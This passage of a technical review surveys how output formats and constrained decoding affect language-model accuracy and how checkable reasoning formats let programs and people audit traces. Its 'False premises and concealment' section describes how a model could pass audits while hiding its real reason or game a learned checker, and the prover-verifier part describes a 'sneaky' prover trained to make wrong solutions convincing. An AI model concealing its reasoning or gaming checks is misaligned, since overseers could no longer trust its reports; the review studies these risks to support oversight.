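When asked for a format, the models wrote a shorter answer in 71% of pairs, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, whether the answer got shorter or longer. This fits the theory that models need to write out their steps, although some other disruption could have caused both the changes in length and the errors.

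Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format, so the loss is avoidable. Nobody outside the companies knows whether training on structured output explains this. The models were small or fast commercial ones, not their companies' strongest.

GPT-5.4 nano did well except when a decoder enforced a format other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points with enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON did not lower its mathematics score. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its structured output mainly on JSON.

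Verma reached the opposite conclusion about the cause in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Lee and colleagues' results show that the decoder can cause most of the accuracy loss in at least one model, GPT-5.4 nano. So how much of the loss comes from the prompt and how much from the decoder probably varies between models. A hospital would have to measure both effects on its own assistant.

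### When masking cannot reduce accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the effect of constrained decoding depends on the type of constraint. They distinguish three:

- A format constraint fixes the layout, such as a JSON object with an "answer" field.
- A validity constraint rules out impossible answers, for example by requiring a whole number from 0 to 999.
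- A reasoning constraint limits the reasoning trace itself.

They proved that the first two cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the model has read a prompt $x$ and already written a trace $R$, and the right answer $Y^*$ is $T$ tokens long. Applying the masking formula to each token of that answer gives

$$P_C(Y^*\mid x,R)=\frac{P(Y^*\mid x,R)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}.$$

Each $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the right answer less likely. If the model would write the right answer, "interaction", with probability 0.7 and start with a forbidden "Probably" with probability 0.2, masking raises the probability of "interaction" to 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%.

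The proof assumes that the right answer satisfies the constraint, which is not always true. Models often wrap JSON in code-block markers, and many programs accept this. If the decoder's grammar forbids the markers but the examiner would accept them, the constraint blocks some correct outputs and the guarantee fails. It also fails if the right answer about Ana's drug is "no record of this drug" and the form has no such option.

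Even when the guarantee holds, it may not be the one a hospital wants. In the earlier example, if "interaction" is the correct answer, accuracy is 40% with or without the constraint, consistent with the proof. But the constraint raises the chance of a wrong "no interaction" answer from 6% to 60%. The proof treats "no record of this drug" and "no interaction" as equally wrong, although a pharmacist would follow up the first and might act on the second.

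Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten as problem solvers and one to extract answers. With the prompt and expected format held fixed, format and validity constraints together almost always improved accuracy. These are some of their results on Last Letter when the model reasoned freely and then answered in JSON:

| Accuracy on Last Letter (%) | No constraint | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
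| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

The format constraint did little here because the models already followed the format. The validity constraint required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday". With the constraint, it wrote "aady". But the constraint also makes errors harder to notice, because a wrong answer can no longer be recognized by its length.

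Their largest gains are less informative. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside JSON on GSM8K, constraints raised its score from 0% to 87%. But only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies parsed under the study's strict rules, so the gain shows that constraints made its answers parseable and isn't evidence that they improved its mathematics.

### Small models and valid wrong answers

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) counted outputs that fit the required format but give the wrong answer. The main experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a JSON object that had room only for the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and valid wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share of answers that were both correct and valid fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%,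 because without enforcement many correct answers came in broken JSON. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement.

Ray's more striking result comes from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 calendar requests into JSON for a scheduling tool. The model got 91.5% of them right when prompted for JSON and 48.0% when a decoder enforced the format. Every output was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar would accept.

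This is hard to reconcile with the masking formula. If a model already writes only what the decoder allows, masking removes nothing and its answers should stay the same. The decoder may have been stricter than the validity test, for instance about spacing or the order of fields, or the two conditions may have differed in some other way. Ray doesn't isolate the cause. The result is a good reason to test the software before relying on the proof, but it is weak evidence that enforcement in general makes small models bad at arranging meetings.

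Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, mostly found that enforcing an output format improved results. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters did 14 tasks, such as copying details from a receipt into JSON. Enforcing the format made every output valid and raised the content score of Llama 3.2 1B from 77% to 99%. It also fixed prices that models had written as text instead of numbers. It did not help when Qwen3-0.6B requested only a web search in a task that also required sending an email, because the format allowed only one action. In another case, an email with the body "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." received full marks because the scoring checked only that a body existed. Chavan's tasks need much less reasoning than Ray's arithmetic and logic problems, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

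### Why constraining the reasoning could help or hurt

The proof takes the trace as given, so it does not cover a constraint on the trace itself. In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, accuracy is zero if such a constraint excludes every trace that leads to the right answer, and 100% if it allows only good traces with right answers, but any realistic constraint removes some good traces and some bad ones. Its net effect on accuracy then depends on which traces it removes.

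Suppose the hospital's assistant checks a patient in one of three ways:

| Method | How often the model uses it | How often it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line-by-line list of drugs | 30% | 95% |
| Ordinary prose | 50% | 80% |
| Guess without reasoning | 20% | 40% |

The model's overall accuracy is 76.5%. If a format prevents guessing and the model divides its answers between the other two methods in the same proportions as before, accuracy rises to about 86%. If the format prevents prose but allows guessing, accuracy falls to 73%, even though the best method is still available. To predict a format's effect, the hospital would need to know how often the model uses each method and how accurate each one is, information it usually won't have.

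Lee and colleagues found that output formats can help models on logic puzzles. When OLMo 3.1 32B answered in free text, it guessed without reasoning 16% of the time, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. JSON made it reason in sequence, and it solved more of the puzzles.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of requiring the reasoning trace to begin with "Let's think step by step". On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores varied by three to six points between runs, so chance could account for part of either change. A fixed opening phrase also restricts reasoning far less than a ban on "or" or "not" would.

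### Reasoning first, formatting later

The studies largely agree that the remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to write in the format. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the open models.

In the first method, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer into the required format in response to a second request. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. In the second method, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. In writing tasks, converting a finished text recovered much of the lost quality, but the scratchpad did not fix the loss.

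*Thinking Before Constraining* describes a method that takes less compute. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and the decoder then enforces a JSON answer. When the triggers included an opening brace, which starts a JSON object, accuracy on GSM8K fell by over 30%, because braces also occur in mathematical notation and the model's reasoning was cut off. Using only the token that marks the end of a reply avoided this. Llama 3 8B then scored 77.9% on GSM8K, against 74.7% for a two-step conversion and 48.9% for reasoning inside JSON, and the method added 5 to 20 tokens.

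Nguyen and colleagues also report gains of up to 32% over CRANE, which applies its grammar between markers in the reasoning. That comparison is less reliable because they took CRANE's scores from its original paper but graded their own method's formulas by hand, since some reference answers were faulty.

### What JSON leaves unrestricted

The "reason" field in these formats accepts any text, so a model can fill it with "or", "not", vague claims and invalid inferences and still produce valid JSON. XML, Markdown and LaTeX also allow this, but description logics such as EL limit what a line can state. Recent models lose little accuracy when they answer in formats like JSON, which helps anyone who needs readable answers. But this is poor evidence about how much accuracy a model would lose if it had to reason in a language whose inferences a program can check.

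Leaving the reasoning unrestricted and constraining only the answer avoids the loss of accuracy, but it also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Thinking Before Constraining* presents its method with an example in which Llama 3 8B must track five dancers as they swap partners and say who ends up with Bob. The trace correctly pairs Claire with Lola after the first swap. After the second, which does not involve Claire, it pairs Bob with Lola, who should still be dancing with Claire. The trace makes more mistakes of this kind but still arrives at the right partner, Helga, and the decoder turns this into a valid JSON answer. If the format had required a full list of couples after every swap, a simple program could have rejected the trace at the second swap, because two dancers had the same partner.

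## Experiments on models that write their reasoning in a checkable format

Several research groups have built formats that let a program find mistakes like the one in the dancers' trace. Some groups have the model reason in the format from the start, while others let it reason in English and then have a model translate the result into the format.

### Traces that look like Python

Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained models to write traces in a syntax like that of the programming language Python. Each step has a name from a small vocabulary designed for the task, and it marks its inputs and outputs. A trace about Ana in this style might look like this:

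```
list_rules(policy)          -> ["A", "B", "C"]
list_prescriptions(record)  -> ["ibuprofen", "paracetamol"]
eval_rule("A", record)      -> "applies: ibuprofen and kidney disease"
eval_rule("B", record)      -> "holds: both drugs are approved"
decide(results)             -> "stop the order"
```

The model itself writes the text after the arrow, just as it would write an English sentence. No code executes these steps, including `eval_rule`. The format controls what kinds of step the model can take, but the model can still reach any verdict within a step.

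The model first learned to imitate example traces through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. As a result, the model reasoned in this format without users having to ask for it in each prompt.

The resulting models scored nearly ten percentage points higher than other models of similar size on the kinds of task they were trained for. They were competitive with specialised models on medical benchmarks outside their training, but remained behind specialised models on mathematics. Some of the gain may come from the extra training and not from the format. Even so, the result is better than with JSON-style formats, which often lowered the scores of models without such training.

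Because the step names are fixed, a short program can look for omissions. One audit tests whether a trace has one `eval_rule` step for every rule. Ana's trace fails, because it lists three rules and evaluates only two. In Leng and colleagues' experiment, 14.0% of traces failed this audit. The failing traces had the right answer 21% of the time and the passing traces 47% of the time. For 1,000 traces, that works out as follows:

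| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails the audit | 29 | 111 |
| Passes the audit | 404 | 456 |

About four in five traces that failed the audit had a wrong answer, so a failure is a useful warning. But the audit flagged only a fifth of all the wrong answers, and more than half of the traces that passed also had a wrong answer. A hospital could use the audit to choose which cases a pharmacist should look at first, but it could not safely skip the rest.

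Harder cases may also produce both missing steps and wrong answers, without the missing steps causing the wrong answers. When many rules apply to a patient, the case is harder to assess, and the longer trace gives the model more chances to leave out a rule.

Someone has to write an audit like this by hand for each task. Leng and colleagues also tried audits that learn which sequences of steps are typical and flag unusual ones. These learned audits picked out probable errors too, though an unusual trace can be correct. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every audit and still reason wrongly. For example, Ana's trace would pass if the model added an `eval_rule` line for rule C with a false verdict.

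### Types and units in arithmetic

A format can restrict the content of a step as well as its name. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) does this for school arithmetic. Every number in a trace has a type, such as whole number or fraction, and a unit, such as dollars or a count of objects. The model can add, subtract, multiply or divide numbers, or sum a list. Addition requires identical units, so a program can reject a step that adds six dollars to twenty raspberries.

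The idea comes from the Curry–Howard correspondence, a mathematical result that matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. Checking a proof then means checking that a program is well typed, as Lean does. Perrier treats a model's trace as a program and looks for a well-typed path from the numbers in the question to the answer.

One of the questions concerns a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones. The trace, lightly reformatted, is:

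```
v1 = 6 [count]
v2 = 20 [count]
v3 = 67 [count]
t1 = v1 × v2 = 120 [count]
t2 = t1 + v3 = 187 [count]
```

This passes, as it should. But a trace that added all three numbers to get 93 would also satisfy the type and unit rules, because all three are counts and the sum is correct. The rules can catch a trace that mixes dollars with raspberries, but not one that applies the wrong operation to numbers with the same unit.

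Perrier had GPT-5 write three such programs for each of 199 questions from GSM8K. A gate accepted or rejected each program. The system gave the most common answer among the accepted programs, or no answer if the gate rejected all three. The strict version of the gate required only 80% of steps to meet their preconditions, so a program with one bad step in five could still pass. The relaxed version required 30%.

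| | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with an accepted program | 140 of 199 | 112 of 199 |
| Accuracy over all 199 questions | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Accuracy of accepted programs | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy of rejected programs | 40.9% | 42.4% |

These figures imply that the system was right on 139 of the 140 questions it answered with the relaxed gate, and on 108 of 112 with the strict one. Nearly all its lost marks came from unanswered questions. The last two rows cover 1,200 programs, about twice as many as 199 questions would produce, so they seem to come from a larger sample.

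Perrier compares the 69.8% with a baseline of 19.6%, but the baseline model had to answer without writing any steps, so the difference mostly measures the value of writing steps at all. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 77% on GSM8K in free text in Tam and colleagues' tests. The experiment gives better evidence that a type check can separate good traces from bad ones than it does that typed reasoning beats ordinary reasoning.

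When Perrier enforced the format with a rigid grammar, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 48.9%. Removing the type check lowered accuracy to 41.2%.

Perrier describes a well-typed program as a certificate of faithfulness. That is too strong, because a program's steps can be valid without being the ones that led to the answer. Perrier also compared the programs with the model's ordinary English reasoning. In 43% of cases every operation matched a line of English, and in 19% fewer than half of the operations did. Perrier concedes that the traces do not necessarily drive the model's answers.

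### Checking by program where possible and by model elsewhere

Most problems are not pure arithmetic. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, designed a language for problems that mix calculation with ordinary English. A model first reasons freely, and a translating model then turns its trace into four kinds of step:

| Step | Content | How the system checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
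| COMPUTE | a formula and the new value of a variable | a program evaluates the formula |
| ASSUME | a premise from the problem | an audit model judges whether it fits the problem |
| DEDUCE | a claim, its premises and a pattern of inference, such as modus ponens | a program tests whether the premises come earlier, and an audit model judges whether the claim follows |
| CONCLUDE | the final answer | an audit model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

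The language also has constraints, which must hold either throughout or at the end. If a robot must avoid the square at (2, 3), a program can check the robot's position after every step. The audit model checks any constraint that nobody can write as a formula.

The permitted patterns of inference include "direct deduction", a fallback for steps that fit no other pattern. It allows a DEDUCE step to contain almost any inference that an English sentence could. The model still has to name its premises, so the auditor can check a single step against them instead of assessing a whole page of reasoning.

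When a check fails, the system sends the first model the failed step and the reason it failed, and the model tries again. This can happen up to five times. After the fifth failure, the system returns the latest answer anyway, so an answer from VeryTrace may not have passed its checks.

In the fairest test, Zhong and colleagues compared their method with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions in English to check its own answer. They used one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, in every role.

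| Accuracy (%) | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
| Inferring family relationships from stories | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

VeryTrace's advantage over the English method in mathematics is a single problem out of 30. The planning result is much stronger, with a gain of 19 points across 300 trials. The formal language brought no advantage on family relationships. This pattern makes sense because a program can track a robot's position exactly but has to leave most inferences about relatives to the audit model.

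Llama 3.3 70B improved more on some tests, such as planning, where its score rose from 8.7% to 36.3%. But the stronger Qwen model translated and audited Llama's traces, so some of the improvement may have come from Qwen's ability, passed on through its feedback.

### A small language with a solver

In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) used models small enough to run on a personal computer. The models only translated problems into a restricted language, and a solver did all the reasoning to find the answers.

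The language has a finite list of things, each with an optional type. Its main statements are `before(x, y)`, `after(x, y)`, `position(x, n)` and `type_before(s, t)`, which means that everything of type s comes before everything of type t. The language has no functions, and its statements can only be about things on the list, so the solver has only finitely many orders to consider.

Ramírez and Alvarez rejected full first-order logic, partly because small models write its syntax unreliably. A bare list of "before" statements would have been easier to write but would have suited only narrow ordering tasks. Levesque and Brachman described this tradeoff, but here the language must also be one that a particular model can translate into reliably, a requirement that did not arise for human engineers in the same way.

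A program rejects unknown names, types with no members and impossible positions. It also checks each extracted constraint against the part of the problem it came from. On 120 generated ordering problems, Qwen3-4B got 98.3% right this way with one call to the model, compared with 70.0% when taking the most common of five ordinary answers. On 120 logic puzzles adapted from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, the same two methods scored 93.3% and 28.3%.

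The method did not always help. On problems with type constraints, Qwen did better when it answered directly, and another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, often failed to produce a usable translation. The successes show that a small model can sometimes translate a puzzle it can't solve, but not that it reasons better in a formal language.

Another weakness is that the solver returns any order that satisfies the constraints. Suppose a problem states that ingestion comes before training and training comes before testing, but the model leaves out the second statement. The solver may then return any of three orders: ingestion–training–testing, ingestion–testing–training or testing–ingestion–training. Comparing the one extracted constraint with the text won't expose the omission, because that constraint is correct. For a puzzle with a unique solution, the program could search for a second order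 and report an error if it found one.

### Proofs in a minimal notation

None of these languages requires the model to write a complete logical proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models on writing whole proofs, checking proofs, and filling in gaps in them. Most of the tasks use NDL, a small language for natural deduction, which is a way of writing proofs in short steps that each follow a named rule.

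The side-effect example from the language FL shows what such a proof involves. Let S mean that a drug has a side effect and A that it is approved. In ordinary logical notation, the proof is:

1. S → A (premise)
2. ¬S → A (premise)
3. S ∨ ¬S (excluded middle)
4. A (by cases, from 1, 2 and 3)

Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose a minimal notation because its rules fit in a short prompt, so a low score is less likely to mean that the model doesn't know the notation. A program can judge every step consistently, without a human or a second model. The letters also have no meaning outside the problem, which prevents a model from relying on remembered facts.

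The same reasons favor such a notation over controlled English, a form of English with a fixed grammar and vocabulary. A checker for controlled English first has to convert each sentence into logic, and a word like "opioid" would let the model guess a conclusion from its medical knowledge. Such guessing is a defect in a test of pure reasoning, but an overseer in a hospital would want the model to use what it knows about opioids, so the second reason does not apply to every use.

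Proof writing separated models that looked similar on ordinary mathematics tests:

| Accuracy (%) | MATH 500, final answers | Basic proof writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6 | 35 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 |

On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and its o4-mini scored 6%. All these models date from 2025. The strongest systems in the study did well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solved the hardest ones. More recent models have written long research proofs in Lean.

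The checker in this study ignores small slips in notation and looks for the first real error. Using it, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often planned a proof well but made mistakes in carrying it out. Overseers should also separate notation slips from reasoning errors when they measure how much a format harms performance. If a checker counts a misspelled rule name as a reasoning error, the format will look more harmful than it is.

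Models also often wrote an invalid inference in the middle of a proof but rejected the same inference when given it alone. One such error would be to conclude that a drug is an opioid because it is a sedative and all opioids are sedatives. This inconsistency is promising for step-by-step audits, because a model may be able to catch its own mistakes when given one step at a time.

### Reasoning in the format or translating afterwards

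Leng and colleagues' models write directly in their format, while VeryTrace translates a finished English trace. *VeriCoT* (2025) also translates afterwards, turning each English step into first-order logic and using a solver to test whether the step follows. It also lists, in English, the premises a reader has to accept. Traces that passed had right answers more often than traces in general. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, similarly rewrite a finished solution as typed steps, each with its own justification. They argue that proof assistants such as Lean can't handle most of the problems people ask about, and that a single score from a judging model leaves nothing to audit.

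Translating a model's reasoning into a checkable format afterwards avoids any loss of accuracy from the format, since the model reasons as it normally would. It also works with commercial models that an overseer cannot retrain. Having the model reason directly in the format requires either training, as in Leng and colleagues' study, or a prompt or grammar that may lower accuracy.

A native trace is the text that the model read back as it worked out its answer, whereas a translated trace is a separate document. Translation errors can make the checker reject good reasoning, and a translator that silently corrects the model's mistake can make the checker accept reasoning that the model never wrote.

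Zhong and colleagues worried particularly that a translator would make a trace look consistent when it wasn't. Suppose the hospital's prompt includes rule B, but the model's trace doesn't apply it. A translator that has seen the trace might leave rule B out of the list of constraints, and the checker would then find no error. VeryTrace therefore has a model extract the constraints from the prompt before any translator sees the trace.

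This precaution raised the mathematics score from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem, and the score on small planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7%. The score on family relationships fell slightly, from 70.7% to 69.3%. The precaution can't help if the extracting model misunderstands the prompt.

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, a manuscript under review in 2026, takes an approach closer to description logic. Experts write the concepts and rules in advance. The model only turns a text into statements about individuals, such as "Ana is prescribed ibuprofen", and a rule reasoner draws the conclusions. If the hospital worked this way, people could write and review rule B once, and the model could not mistranslate it for each new patient, though it could still get the facts about a patient wrong.

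### A valid proof of the wrong formula

A translation error can survive every logical check. Suppose Ana takes paracetamol, which is approved, and ibuprofen, which in this example is not. A translator might turn rule B into any of these formulas, where d ranges over all the drugs in the hospital:

| Formula | Meaning | True for Ana? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∀d (prescribed(ana, d) → approved(d)) | Every drug Ana takes is approved | no |
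| ∃d (prescribed(ana, d) ∧ approved(d)) | Ana takes at least one approved drug | yes |
| ∃d (prescribed(ana, d) → approved(d)) | Some drug is either approved or not prescribed to Ana | yes |
| ∀d (approved(d) → prescribed(ana, d)) | Ana takes every approved drug | no |
| ∀d (prescribed(ana, d) ∧ approved(d)) | Ana takes every drug, and every drug is approved | no |

Only the top formula expresses rule B. The formula below it has a two-line certificate: Ana takes paracetamol, and paracetamol is approved. Any sound checker will accept this certificate, and the hospital will give her an unapproved drug. Ramírez and Alvarez write that a solver can "correctly solve the wrong formal problem".

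The bottom two formulas are also wrong, but they would block almost every patient, and staff would soon complain. The two formulas that begin with ∃ are more dangerous because they clear almost everybody, and nobody complains about a missing warning. Ordinary use therefore tends to expose translations that are too strict but not those that are too weak.

People can catch wrong formulas by testing each one on invented patients for whom they already know the right verdict. A patient with one approved and one unapproved drug shows that both ∃ formulas are wrong, and a patient with two approved drugs shows that the bottom two are wrong. This testing takes little effort for a rule that the hospital will use thousands of times, but it is much less practical if a model writes new formulas for every trace.

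Another defence is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. This works only if the translation is literal. A model might translate a formula that means "Ana takes at least one approved drug" as "Ana's medication is approved", which sounds like rule B.

Rule C is harder because its wording could refer to the record or to the patient. A formula for either meaning is a reasonable translation, so comparing the formula with the sentence won't show which meaning the hospital needs, and someone has to ask a doctor.

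### False premises and concealment

These experiments provide evidence that programs can catch omitted steps, bad arithmetic and invalid inferences, at least in models that are trying to answer correctly. They provide much less evidence about whether programs can catch false premises. A GSM8K problem contains all the necessary facts, which are assumed to be true, but a hospital record can leave out a drug, such as Ana's naproxen. VeryTrace's audit model only compares assumptions with the problem it receives. VeriCoT leaves premises in English so that people can judge them, which helps if the reader knows about the naproxen.

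The results also don't show what would happen if a model tried to hide the reason for its decision. A model that cleared Ana's order because of the consultant's remark could fill in a favourable verdict for each rule and pass the audit. A program could detect a false verdict on rule B if it could compare the prescriptions with the approved list, but it can't check a step such as "the benefit outweighs the risk", where the verdict is the model's own judgement. Detecting that kind of concealment requires evidence on faithfulness, which the format alone doesn't provide.

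A checker can also become less reliable when a model responds to it. *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) analyses how many examples a program needs to learn to recognise faulty traces. The easiest goal is to make few mistakes on traces drawn at random from a fixed source, but meeting it does not make a checker secure against a model that adapts to its verdicts. If a checker wrongly passes 5% of faulty traces and a model submits five independent faulty traces, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. Error messages could raise that chance further by showing the model what to change.

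Training can have a similar effect. If a developer rewarded a model for including one `eval_rule` line per rule, the model would soon stop leaving lines out. But it could fill them with guesses, and a trace that passed the audit might then be no more likely to have the right answer than one that failed.

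## Studies of whether people can read formal reasoning

A program can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether the premises are true or whether a formula means what its writer intended. People have to judge both, so they need to be able to read the notation. Researchers have tested this ability in users of description logics since the 2010s, and more recently in people reading the reasoning traces of language models.

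### Mistakes in reading description logics

Manchester OWL Syntax replaces most logical symbols with English words, so ∀prescribed.Approved becomes "prescribed only Approved". Alan Rector and colleagues reported in 2004 that students found description logics hard to understand even in a notation closer to English. Their evidence came from teaching OWL, so they report common errors but not error rates.

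In 2011, Matthew Horridge and colleagues tested whether people could follow justifications, which are minimal sets of axioms that imply a given conclusion. Engineers read justifications to find out why a program inferred something unexpected. Participants saw some axioms and a conclusion and had to decide whether the conclusion followed. According to *Using Insights from Psychology and Language to Improve How People Reason* (Warren, Mulholland and colleagues, 2017), Horridge's group related the results to a model of difficulty with 12 factors, such as how deeply the expressions were nested. The model predicted difficulty reasonably well.

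In *The usability of description logics*, Warren, Mulholland and colleagues (2014) looked for the constructs that cause trouble. They gave 21 questions to 12 researchers at the Open University, who could consult a handout on the notation throughout. Each question asked whether a conclusion followed from some statements, so guessing would get about 50% right. On 16 of the 21 questions, at most two participants answered incorrectly.

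The hardest question would look like this in hospital terms. Every drug is exactly one of an opioid, an antibiotic, a statin or a diuretic. Drug A is "not (opioid and antibiotic)". Does it follow that A is a statin or a diuretic? It doesn't, because no drug is both an opioid and an antibiotic, so A could still be any of the four. Three of the 12 participants got this right. With "or" instead of "and", the conclusion does follow, and 11 got it right.

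Warren and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory that people reason by imagining the possible cases. "Not (A or B)" leaves only the case where neither holds, while "not (A and B)" leaves that one and two others, and many people seem to stop after imagining the first. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people without training in logic scored 18% on "not (A and B)" and 89% on "not (A or B)", so the Open University researchers did only slightly better.

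Participants were more accurate when the conclusion followed than when it didn't, which matters for audits because an auditor's main job is to catch conclusions that don't follow. Wrong answers took longer than right ones on average, so haste doesn't explain the errors. Participants who knew more about OWL tended to score higher, although some self-rated experts also failed the hardest questions.

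### Reading "only" in rule B

Suppose a trace about another patient, Ben, contains this step:

```
Ben: prescribed only Approved
therefore Ben: prescribed some Approved
```

The step is invalid because rule B also holds for a patient with no prescriptions. It looks valid because, in conversation, "Ben takes only approved drugs" suggests that he takes at least one. Logicians don't count this suggestion as part of the meaning.

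Warren and colleagues tested this misreading in 2015 with a question about people's children. The equivalent question for the hospital is whether defining one class of patient as "prescribed only Approved" and another as "prescribed only (not Approved)" means that no patient can belong to both. It doesn't, because a patient with no prescriptions belongs to both. Of the 28 participants, 50% answered correctly, the score expected from guessing.

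In their 2017 study, Warren and colleagues gave 30 people the same kinds of question with some of the words changed:

| Change in wording | Type of question | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "only" becomes "noneOrOnly" | the question about two classes | 50% | 73% |
| "only" becomes "noneOrOnly", "some" becomes "including" | six questions with one restriction in each statement | 61% | 75% |
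| the same | eight questions with nested restrictions | 62% | 58% |
| "and" becomes "intersection" | "not (A and B)" | 25% | 80% |

The improvements across the six questions and on "not (A and B)" were statistically significant, but the "before" scores come from different people in the earlier studies, so some of the improvement may be due to differences between the participants. The new words did not help with nested restrictions, such as "treated only by doctors who prescribe only approved drugs". A reader has to remember that this phrase includes patients with no doctors, and that doctors who prescribe nothing count as prescribing only approved drugs.

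In 2013, Tobias Kuhn compared controlled English with a simplified version of the Manchester notation by asking people whether statements were true of small diagrams. They understood the English better and needed less time. But understanding one statement is easier than judging what follows from several, as Warren's participants had to do. Controlled English also uses words like "only" and "and", which is why Rector and colleagues warned that natural language can introduce its own ambiguities.

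A checker can't protect the hospital from this kind of misreading. Suppose staff send heart patients home once rule B holds, assuming that every such patient has a prescription. If a doctor forgets to prescribe anything and the empty list is marked as complete in the record, there is a valid proof that rule B holds, and the patient goes home without the drugs she needs.

### Training a model to write for a reader

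Ordinary English can also become unreadable if nobody rewards a model for clarity. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though many still ended in the right answer. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

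The researchers then tried a training game with several rounds:

1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The large model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the next round begins.

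In the main human test, 75 paid contractors made 15,983 judgements. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were correct more often than those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and were just as easy to judge. This is encouraging because the prover's rewards depended only on the known right answers and the small verifier's scores, not on human judgements of clarity.

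But Kirchner and colleagues also found that the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a gap they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. The game also produces a model that is good at deception. In a pilot, ten contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected this result.

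Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the loss of accuracy was avoidable, because their model had used the same text to work out an answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result. Kim and Lee tested this with Llama 2 7B, an old and fairly weak model. The first model solved 57.0% of test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way scored 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

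Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, which is a much weaker requirement than reflecting how the solver found the answer. When the solver is wrong, the translator therefore has to justify a wrong answer. To discourage convincing justifications of wrong answers, the training penalises rewritten solutions that score above average with the verifier when the solver's answer is wrong. This requires knowing the right answers during training. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, so their result shows that the loss of accuracy is avoidable but not that readers benefit.

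### Whether the clearest traces help models most

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared the reasoning traces that models learn from with those that people like to read. They trained four small models to answer questions about overlapping periods, such as which other employer a person had while working for a university. The training examples contained one of four kinds of trace: long traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model; summaries of those traces by GPT-4o mini; explanations of them, also by GPT-4o mini; or short templates that a program filled in with the type of time relation and the relevant facts. A program can check both the relation type and the facts in the template.

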